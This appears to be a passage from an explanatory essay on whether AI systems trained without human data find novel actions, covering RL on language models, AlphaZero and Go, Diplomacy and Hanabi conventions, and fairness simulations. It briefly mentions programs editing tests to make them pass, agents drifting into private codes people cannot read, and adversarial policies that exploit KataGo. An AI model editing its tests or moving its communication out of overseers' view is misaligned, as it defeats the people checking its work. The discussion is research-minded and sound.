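A system trained without human norms may still consider only a tiny fraction of the possible actions. DORA learned without human games, yet it compares 50 actions out of more than 10²⁰. Which actions it compares depends on what has worked in self-play and on which variations its search happens to find.

Bakhtin and colleagues warn that even an untrained proposal network, whose settings are random, may strongly favour some actions for no reason, and that training might then take a long time to rediscover the ones it leaves out. They therefore gave DORA an opening phase in which it drew its candidates at random from all legal actions. A random network may neglect a useful action by accident, whereas a person who has never considered an equally useful one, such as sneaking onto a bus, has at least absorbed a reason not to do it.

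Reward training can also reduce variety. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small language model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Across 16 answers to a problem, the original model used 15.6 distinct openings on average. The trained model used only 3.2, and it consistently began with "Alright, I have this problem". Such a system might consider fewer actions overall, even if it considers some that a person would rule out.

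### New abilities or selected ones

AI researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it better at selecting among those it gained in pretraining. If it only improves selection, the pretrained model, which learned mostly from human text, could already produce everything the trained model does, even if only rarely.

The main test is a measure called pass@k. Researchers draw k answers to each problem and count the problem as solved if at least one is correct. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has about a 92% chance of solving it at k = 256 (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.92). Pass@k therefore shows how reliable a model is when k is low, and gives some idea of what it can propose at all when k is high.

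*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that training made models more reliable but did not widen the range of problems they could solve. On one set of competition problems, the original model solved 10.2% on the first try and 69.1% within 256 tries. After 450 steps of training, it solved 28.3% on the first try but 63.9% within 256. On another test, the original model could solve 23 of 30 problems. A trained version could solve 19, all of which were among those 23.

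Because a model with hundreds of tries will sometimes guess the right number, Yue and colleagues read the working behind the correct answers to the hardest problems in one set. For 24 of the 25 that the original model had solved, they found at least one sound solution. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend what it could solve. They suggest that pretraining is a "double-edged sword" because it helps a model find correct answers that it would almost never find by chance among all possible texts, but also leads it to try mostly what it already knows. AlphaGo Zero started without pretraining and had far fewer possible moves to choose from.

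ProRL's developers argued that their method, which uses much longer reinforcement learning, expands what models can solve. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, tested its models with thousands of tries per question. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, a ProRL model was right on the first try 96% of the time and the original model 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 tries. Across all the tests, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the original never did, but failed to solve 175 that the original could.

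Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled what a small model knew before reinforcement learning. They invented an arithmetic with scrambled symbols and taught each copy of the model to solve problems by working forwards, working backwards, or using either method at random. Each method suits a different type of problem. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, models that knew only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60% correct, while models that knew both learned which to use and got at least 95% right. None of them invented a new method. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise reports that accuracy on mathematics problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

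Selection does not fully explain the effect of training. Zhang and colleagues let the original model write an answer but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. Making the original model favour its own most probable answers more strongly did not help on these problems, but forcing it to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the improvement. A few tokens that the original model would not usually produce can therefore change the rest of its answer.

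A system can also get new options from another model. Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of training. In each round, a teacher model supplied worked solutions to 20 problems at the edge of what the model being trained could solve, and reinforcement learning followed. This raised the share of problems solved within 256 tries by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

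Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026, cited in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, 2026) argue that language models learn new skills in reinforcement learning "by composing old ones". Krishnamurthy and colleagues also saw models get better at chaining steps together, but they describe this as improving an existing strategy. *OMEGA* found that models trained on two skills separately usually failed on problems that required both.

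Pass@k can't show whether a combination is new, because no one can sample enough answers. Wu and colleagues calculated that a model that fails 8,192 times in a row could still have a chance of success as high as 1 in 2,700 on each try. Most of these experiments also used fairly small models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and trained them for much less time than a leading laboratory would.

Suppose a solution needs ten unusual steps in a row, and the pretrained model takes each of them 10% of the time. It would produce the whole solution once in ten billion tries, too rarely to show up in any practical test. If training on easier problems raised the chance of each step to 90%, the solution would appear in about 35% of tries. Every step would have come from pretraining, but the model could now regularly produce a plan that no person had written down.

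## Do systems that learn games without human examples find moves people overlook?

Board games provide the cleanest test of learning without human examples. Developers can train one program on human games and another without them, then have the two play each other. If habit keeps people from considering some good moves, a program that never learned those habits should find those moves.

### Move 37

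The most famous surprising move came from AlphaGo, a program that had learned partly from people. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one. Move 37 of the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) uses the move as its main example of machine knowledge that people lacked.

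An estimate this low is hard to check. It presumably came from the part of AlphaGo that had learned to predict human moves, and even a later, more accurate network trained by Silver and colleagues predicted the human's move only about 60% of the time. If the figure is right, a typical expert would not play the move, but there is about an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 such players would. Others might think of the move and reject it.

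AlphaGo had trained on human experts' games before it found move 37, so the move also can't show what a program gains by learning without human examples.

### Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without seeing any human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. But AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, and Silver and colleagues found that two of the design changes were worth about 600 Elo points each. A gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time.

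AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison for AlphaGo Zero because it used the same learning method and network design but started from human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 to 11. Master also used some hand-written features, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. Master was far stronger than any person. After losing to it 3–0 in 2017, the world's top player, Ke Jie, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports.

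Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design purely to imitate human players. AlphaGo Zero predicted professionals' moves less accurately than this network did, so it played less like a person, but it was beating the network within a day of starting to train.

Much of what AlphaGo Zero learned was nevertheless familiar. After three hours it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do, and after 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and keeping groups of stones alive. It rediscovered five common joseki, or standard corner sequences. After 47 hours it favoured a joseki that professionals also play, but it later switched to a previously unknown variation.

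AlphaGo Zero learned some things about Go in an odd order. Beginners learn about ladders in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in its training. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it, often in a zigzag across the whole board. Perhaps people learn ladders sooner because, after seeing a few steps of the zigzag, they can continue it in their heads to the edge of the board.

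AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human teachers and still rediscovered much of what human players knew, which suggests that this knowledge comes from the game itself. It also found new corner variations, which suggest that players had missed some good moves because they followed custom.

### Human concepts in a self-taught network

A program could play familiar moves for unfamiliar reasons. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network, which was trained without human games. The study used probes, which are simple formulas trained to predict a concept, such as whether the king is in check, from the numbers in one layer of the network. If a probe predicts the concept accurately in new positions, that layer contains information about it.

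Many concepts that were hard to predict from AlphaZero's untrained network became easy to predict as it trained. McGrath and colleagues also tried to reproduce AlphaZero's estimates of who would win using only how many of each kind of piece each side had. The resulting piece values were close to those in chess manuals, where a queen is worth about nine pawns. AlphaZero learned the value of pieces before subtler matters such as king safety.

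Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for, and they do not show that the network uses a concept when it chooses a move. McGrath and colleagues also used an algorithm that picks out recurring patterns in the network without being told what to look for. They could not explain most of the patterns it found in the later layers. The network shares many concepts with people, but it may also have others.

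AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, while those of human players became more varied over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety as entropy, and 2 raised to the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally likely moves. AlphaZero began with 4.32 bits, or all 20 legal moves, and narrowed to 2.86 bits, or about 7, as it discarded moves that failed. In recorded human games from 1400 to 1800, nearly everyone followed the custom of moving the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy was only 0.33 bits, or about 1.3 moves. By the end of the twentieth century, it had slowly risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play, or about 3.7 moves. The comparison is rough, because the human records come mostly from fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

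AlphaZero also developed its own opening preferences. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies on the third move that many experts now consider equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the resulting networks gave one reply a probability of at least 86%, and the remaining two gave the other reply at least 89%. None of the networks learned from human play, so chance events in training must have set their preferences.

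### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack. They began with chess positions in which two versions of the program, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference and that it corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, written as a list of numbers v. If z⁺ is the network's activity at a step of the preferred line and z⁻ its activity at the same step of a rejected line, then v must satisfy

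v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. This means that the concept is at least as present in the preferred line as in the rejected one. Many directions satisfy this, so they chose the one with the smallest total size, which tends to set most of the numbers to zero and leave a simpler concept.

This produced many candidate concepts, some of them useless or already known to people. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions involving the concept, and trained it on some of those positions. They kept a concept only if the training helped this version in positions it hadn't seen. The requirement that it seldom choose the right move before training removed 97.6% of the candidates.

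They then tested whether each remaining concept was new by trying to rebuild its direction from patterns in the network's activity, once using AlphaZero's games and once using grandmasters' games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better match, which removed another 27.1%. This test measures novelty statistically, inside AlphaZero's own network, so it can't establish that no human player ever had the idea.

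Four grandmasters then took part in an experiment: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores, listed anonymously, were:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
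| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. This weakened Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks like a waste of time. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that would have lost the game if the pawn had not moved. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. The new part was combining these ideas in a position where players would normally just develop their pieces.

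The results are encouraging but weak evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. The study had only four players and no comparison group that studied ordinary AlphaZero games. The later puzzles may have been easier, although Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random. They also acknowledge that the lesson may simply have prompted players to look for stranger moves. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so players could improve their scores by getting better at guessing what AlphaZero would do. Kramnik had an advantage in this because he had co-authored the study by McGrath and colleagues.

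An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but didn't trust it enough to play it. The paper suggests that players' training also affects this judgement. Chess teachers tell beginners to control the centre, develop their pieces and get the king to safety, whereas AlphaZero puts less weight on material and more on space and active pieces.

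Some of the differences come from the players' aims. A tired grandmaster who is winning will often simplify the game to avoid mistakes, and one facing a draw may complicate it, hoping the opponent slips. AlphaZero doesn't get tired, and it trained against an opponent as good as itself. A person might therefore see and understand AlphaZero's move but sensibly play another.

### What Go players did next

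Go professionals have changed how they play since AlphaGo. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, to compare each move's chance of winning with that of the program's best choice. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and programs of similar strength became available in 2017.

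Players also began trying new sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen before in their records. Before the new programs arrived, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

Players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of these moves also improved, as did that of moves made after the 20th, by which point nearly every game has reached a position new to both players.

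A natural experiment in Go supports the view that the programs caused the improvement, which the timing alone doesn't prove. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, reports that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The improvement was measured with KataGo, which is itself a Go program, so some of it may only mean that people now play more like Go programs.

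Go professionals could learn from moves they had long neglected, and a move that seemed bizarre in 2016 could be standard a few years later. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* notes that people have called AlphaGo's strategy "alien", but also cites evidence of subtler shifts in Go openings that look less alien in historical context.

### Mistakes that a beginner would avoid

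KataGo can beat any professional in a normal game, yet it makes some mistakes that an amateur would not. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. The adversary lost to amateurs but won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, even though KataGo was searching deeply enough to play far better than any human.

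In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. More search helps only a little. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

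People can learn this strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program, without a computer's help. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

The weakness has proved hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training, which stopped the original adversary completely, but after further training the adversary again won up to 92% of games. Tseng and colleagues then trained KataGo over nine rounds against successively newer adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, still beat it 81% of the time.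 A program with a different network architecture was also vulnerable to the rings. To a person, the new rings looked much like the old ones and were no harder to handle, but the programs did not apply what they had learned about one ring to the next. They seem to lack a simple concept that amateurs learn easily.

KataGo's weakness may not come from learning without human games. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore positions that its copies avoid. They reached this explanation after ruling out the network architecture and did not test it directly. Training on human games might not have helped much, since many people played against KataGo for about three years and apparently none of them exploited the weakness. Another learned system found the strategy that KataGo and its human opponents had overlooked.

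### Games have rules, but few norms

These programs found unfamiliar moves and made unfamiliar mistakes, and people could often learn from both. The programs are alien in the mild sense that people can follow their ideas after seeing them. The grandmasters' mixed results show that some of these ideas are hard to learn, and the unexplained patterns in AlphaZero's network may represent stranger concepts.

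The moves that players had neglected were unfashionable or seemed bad, but none was morally wrong. Conditioning does shape how people play, since a teacher may disapprove when a pupil leaves the king exposed. But sacrificing a queen cheats nobody, and the teacher will be delighted if it works. Editing a test to make it pass is cheating, so a programmer who does it won't get the same approval.

AlphaGo Zero also had no way to break the rules, because its developers limited it to a list of legal moves at every turn. It couldn't distract its opponent or alter the score. Games like these can show whether a system has escaped a human habit, but not whether it would consider something that people forbid.

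Human players follow some norms that aren't in the rulebook. For example, at the end of a game of Go, they usually agree on which stones are dead instead of playing on to capture them. Computer programs usually train with a stricter scoring system that needs no agreement. Wang and colleagues exploited this difference with another adversary, which left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory. With its search turned off, KataGo passed as if the game were settled. The adversary then passed too and won under the stricter rules.

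Resigning is another custom. People resign hopeless games partly out of courtesy, to avoid wasting their opponent's time. AlphaGo Zero also resigned lost games during training, because its developers wanted to save computing time.

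## Do systems that learn without people arrive at human social norms?

A Go program can ignore human customs and still win, because a strong move works whatever the opponent is used to. Customs matter much more when players have to cooperate. For example, even a skilful driver is likely to crash if they ignore which side of the road other people drive on.

### Why cooperation allows many conventions

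Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and each picks a side. Each scores 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they don't.

| | The other keeps left | The other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| You keep left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| You keep right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both drivers keep left, neither can gain by switching alone, so the arrangement is stable. The same is true if both keep right, and the scores favour neither side. If you expect the other driver to keep left with probability p, keeping left scores p on average and keeping right scores 1 − p, so keeping left is better whenever p is above one half. Two learners who practise together can therefore turn a small accidental preference into a firm rule. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) gives the example of self-driving cars that learn in a simulator to avoid each other, but drive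 on the wrong side for the society they will enter.

In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. Sound self-play methods for such games approach a strategy that, in a balanced game, won't lose on average against anyone (Bakhtin et al., 2022). Cooperative tasks offer no such guarantee, because they may have many workable conventions and people may use only a few. If a task involves ten independent choices like which side of the road to drive on, two groups that settle them separately have a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing on all ten.

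### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

DORA, which learned Diplomacy by self-play without data from human games, has played in both kinds of setting. In the two-player version, which is purely competitive, it played 26 games against top human players and took 87% of the points, winning all 13 games it played as Austria.

In the full game of Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and can hardly make progress without temporary allies. In the version that AI researchers mostly study, players can't talk and have to communicate through their moves. One player's army can support another's attack, but the support counts only if it matches the attack exactly. Two players may want to attack a third and still fail because they expected different armies to lead.

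Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA in this game in 2021 by placing one copy of an agent among six copies of another. The agents it played against had all learned from human games. DipNet imitates human players, SearchBot adds search to what it learned from them, and HumanDNVI-NPU then trained further by self-play. If all seven players did equally well, each would score 14.3%.

| One copy of | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six HumanDNVI-NPUs | Among six DORAs |
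|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 45.6% | 36.3% | – | 3.2% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | 2.2% | – |

A lone DORA scored 11.0% among SearchBots, and a lone SearchBot scored 1.1% among DORAs. Both scores are below the 14.3% average, as you would expect if the two had learned different conventions. If they differed only in skill, the better player should have scored above 14.3%. Skill still mattered, because DORA did better than average among the weak DipNets.

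Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a second DORA from a different random start. When one copy of either DORA played against six copies of the other, it scored only 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which DORA was the single copy. Each training run had therefore produced its own conventions, rather than ones that all such systems share, and the two DORAs' conventions differed from each other as much as from SearchBot's.

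DORA later played 50 games against people in a tournament that Bakhtin and colleagues ran for their 2022 paper. Its average score was 13%, close to an equal share, and it ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five games. It could still compete despite its unfamiliar conventions, but it was mediocre after decisively beating experts in the two-player game.

The tournament mainly tested Diplodocus, an agent that learned by self-play with a penalty for leaving an anchor policy based on human games. Its training algorithm models players as differing in how closely they follow the anchor. Diplodocus itself follows the anchor only loosely, so it can predict that others will follow human conventions while choosing whatever works best against them. The 62 human participants played 200 games, each with six people and one AI agent. Two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third,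 with average scores of 27% and 26%. A person who averaged 25% over 13 games came second. Bakhtin and colleagues say that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

Another agent, DNVI, began with networks trained on human games, but it moved away from human play as it trained further by ordinary self-play. It scored 15% in a mixed field of AI agents, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

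### Reading hints in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see their partners' cards but not their own. A hint names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. Hints are scarce, so players try to infer more from them than their literal meaning. If your partner uses a hint to point out a single red card in your hand, you may reasonably guess that you can play it now.

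Agents that learn by self-play can arrive at conventions far from human ones. In an example from the card game Hanabi in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), hinting "blue" comes to mean "play the first card from the left". Such a code is efficient between copies of one agent but useless with anyone else. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) reports that one self-play agent averaged 24.0 points with itself and 3.0 with partners it hadn't trained with.

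Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a way to discourage these codes without using human games. Their method randomly relabels the colours for each player during training, so one player's blue may be the other's red. A code that depends on the word "blue" then fails, and the agents have to learn strategies that work under any labelling. In the survey by Siu and colleagues, an Other-Play agent averaged 15.8 points with people, compared with 9.2 for a self-play agent. Yet that self-play agent had scored 21.1 with separately trained AI partners, so AI systems can evidently share conventions with one another that people don't.

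Siu and colleagues also had 29 people play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. Experienced players rated the Other-Play agent lower than novices did, perhaps because they had more conventions that it could violate.

Off-belief learning, a method that trains agents in levels, has come closer to human play. A level 1 agent learns to treat its partner's past actions as if they were random, so it takes hints literally. A level 2 agent interprets those actions as the choices of a level 1 player, and so on. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) paired agents with stand-ins for human players, which they had trained on more than 100,000 two-player human games. A level 4 agent scored 21.04 with the stand-ins, although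 it was trained without any human games. Plain self-play scored 10.16, and the best agent trained on a small sample of human games scored 19.41. The stand-ins scored 22.76 with each other.

In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) propose a way to measure how much Hanabi players gain from unspoken meaning. For every card played, they calculate the chance that it would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. The convention gap is this predicted failure rate minus the actual one. If the literal information implies that 40% of a player's cards will fail and only 15% do, the gap is 25 percentage points. The measured gap was 26.2 points for pairs of people on a Hanabi website. For off-belief agents, it rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. A gap doesn't prove that partners share a rule, because it also appears when a player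 simply tends to hint at playable cards.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) breaks down the gap between agents and people into 21 types of situation. The average difference fell from 15.9 points at level 1 to 4.1 at level 2. A single step of reasoning about why a partner gave a hint therefore reproduces much of what people do.

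The main exception was a hint meant to get a player to play a card other than the ones it points out. When people played a card right after a colour hint about a different card, their gap was 61.3 points, compared with 13.7 for level 5 agents. No level came close to the human gap in these situations, which made up only about 4% of human plays. The people belonged to a community that publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so they didn't have to work out this convention themselves.

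### Fair shares without human examples

Conventions about which side of the road to drive on or what a hint means benefit everyone who follows them. Fairness is a harder test, because a larger share for one person leaves less for another. Economists study it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything.

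*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that human proposers typically offer 40% to 50% of the money, and about half of responders refuse offers below 20%. If both cared only about money, responders should accept any offer above zero, and proposers who expect this should offer the smallest possible amount.

These figures vary widely between societies. In 2001, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported that average offers ranged from 26% to 58% across 15 small-scale societies. The Machiguenga of Peru made the lowest offers and rarely refused one. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half. The researchers linked these refusals to a local custom that accepting a large gift creates an obligation.

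Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, asked whether learners with no human examples would also split money evenly. They simulated two players who met again and again, taking turns as proposer and responder. The proposer could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the money, and the responder could set any of these as the least they would accept. Each player stored a value Q for every choice in every situation, where the situation was what both players had done in the previous round. After each round, the player updated the value of the choice just made:

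new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, so a small α means a long memory. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. When α was small and γ was large, the players nearly always ended up offering and demanding half.

A responder with a long horizon can gain by refusing a low offer. Suppose, for simplicity, that one player always responds and that the proposer raises the offer from 0.3 to 0.5 after a single refusal. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, accepting 0.3 forever is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3, while refusing once and then receiving 0.5 forever is worth 0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.5, so refusing is better. With γ at 0.1, accepting is worth about 0.33 and refusing only about 0.06. In the simulations, the proposer doesn't always raise the offer, and when it doesn't, the responder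 goes back to accepting 0.3.

Fairness failed to develop when either condition was missing. Players with long memories but short horizons settled on the low offer, while those with long horizons but short memories never developed stable habits. When players had neither, responders accepted anything and proposers chose almost at random. The size of the low offer also mattered. When it was 0.1, nearly all players chose the even split, but when it was 0.45, only about half did, because responders had little to gain by refusing it.

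The setup made the even split much easier to find. It was one of only three options, and the players had 100 million rounds with the same partner, whereas people often make fair offers to strangers they will never meet again. In their 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues report that similar learners come to trust each other under the same conditions, but accept that other theories of learning might fit human behaviour equally well.

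Other selfish learners are much worse at reaching cooperation. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player can give up 1 point to give the other 2. Both score higher if both give than if neither does, but each can score higher still by taking without giving. The selfish learners tried small changes of strategy and kept those that raised their own score against the partner's current strategy. Only about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and in the great majority neither player ended up giving anything. Because this learning rule didn't account for the partner also learning, it rejected changes that lowered a player's score now, even if they would have taught the partner to cooperate.

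When McAvoy and colleagues replaced one of two selfish learners with one that tried to raise the pair's total score and keep the two scores equal, most pairs cooperated. They also analysed data from people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and concluded that selfish learning could not explain their behaviour when fairness and payoff conflicted. Fairness can raise a player's score when the same players meet repeatedly, but whether a learner discovers this depends on how it learns.

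### Private codes and language models

Language is the clearest example of a convention that training from scratch won't reproduce. Bakhtin and colleagues note that agents trained by self-play in a game with free communication would almost certainly not end up speaking English. English has no advantage over the countless other codes that would work as well.

Agents that start out with English can also lose it. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained two programs on human dialogues about dividing up items such as books and hats, then rewarded them for getting good deals. When both programs kept learning from reward, their messages drifted away from human language. The researchers prevented this by letting only one program learn and keeping the other as it was after training on the human dialogues. The drift doesn't require a hidden motive, because training that rewards only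 the deal doesn't favour grammar that the other program doesn't need.

Groups of language models can form conventions too. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired up copies of a language model and asked each to pick a name from a list, giving points when both picked the same one. Each copy was given only the record of its own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on a single name. Some names won more often than others even when individual copies showed no preference at the start.

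These groups show that a convention can spread without anyone planning it, but they don't show what systems would do without human data. The models had already been trained on vast amounts of human text, much of it about people coordinating. The names also came from a human alphabet, and the instructions explained in English that matching would earn points. DORA began without human text, a human alphabet or English instructions.

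Training on human text doesn't guarantee that a model will use a particular group's conventions, either. When Dizdarević and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, play two-player Hanabi with their stand-ins for human players, it averaged 5.43 points. When given a description of the players' conventions, it averaged 9.91, but it still had trouble applying them and scored zero in at least half of its games. Newer models may do better.

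### What depends on the situation and what depends on history

Hu and colleagues use a game to show when a situation alone can determine a convention. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two agents trained separately by self-play each settle on one of the nine better levers, so they match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. If both reason that a stranger can't tell the nine apart, they will pull the 0.9 lever and score 0.9 every time. Any careful reasoner could find this convention without any shared history.

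People often coordinate without such an odd lever. Someone who has lost a friend in New York City can go to a famous landmark and hope that the friend does the same. This works because both know which places are famous. A system that had learned only the city's street plan would have no reason to choose the same spot.

Many norms come partly from the situation and partly from history. Programs that had to rely on each other's code for long enough might learn not to edit tests, because a program that did so would later run into the bugs it had hidden. This is a guess, but the simulated responders learned to refuse low offers in a similar way. The programs would have no reason to reinvent the customs that go with the norm, such as which files count as tests or whose permission you need to change one.

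Self-interest in repeated dealings also can't explain norms that protect people who can't retaliate. The simulated proposers offered half because the responder could refuse. If the responder had to accept any offer, the proposer would have nothing to lose by offering the minimum. In experiments with this version, called the dictator game, many people still give something away.

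## Does training on human text give a language model a human way of reasoning?

A language model can learn from text that many people share money in the dictator game. Books, forums and code repositories are full of human norms, so training on them influences a model, but children learn norms in a different way. A child who trips a classmate gets told off and may feel ashamed. A model in pretraining only has to predict the next words of a story in which a boy trips a classmate and a teacher gets angry. It takes no part in the events and is penalized only for predicting badly.

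The training text also includes writing by people who break norms. To predict a tax cheat's forum posts, a model has to account for cheating. It learns norms as facts about what people do and say, and those facts affect its behaviour because it writes by sampling from its predictions. A model that predicts that programmers won't tamper with tests usually won't tamper with them either. Researchers disagree about whether this gives it anything like a human way of reasoning.

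### The predictor and the people it predicts

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training on human text doesn't give a language model a human way of reasoning. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that pretraining rewards a model for predicting many different people, that the machinery for doing this differs from the machinery for being one of them, and that training builds whatever predicts best. They conclude that we shouldn't expect a model to become much like a human inside, however human its writing looks.

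One analogy compares a language model to an excellent actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She gets to know them as individuals, but she doesn't become drunk. If she did, her predictions would get worse, because she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. So someone who kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would learn to keep her sober.

People sometimes predict what an angry friend will do by letting themselves feel a little angry. Yudkowsky and Soares say this works because human brains share a basic structure. They argue that a language model can't use itself as a template in this way because it starts out nothing like the people it predicts.

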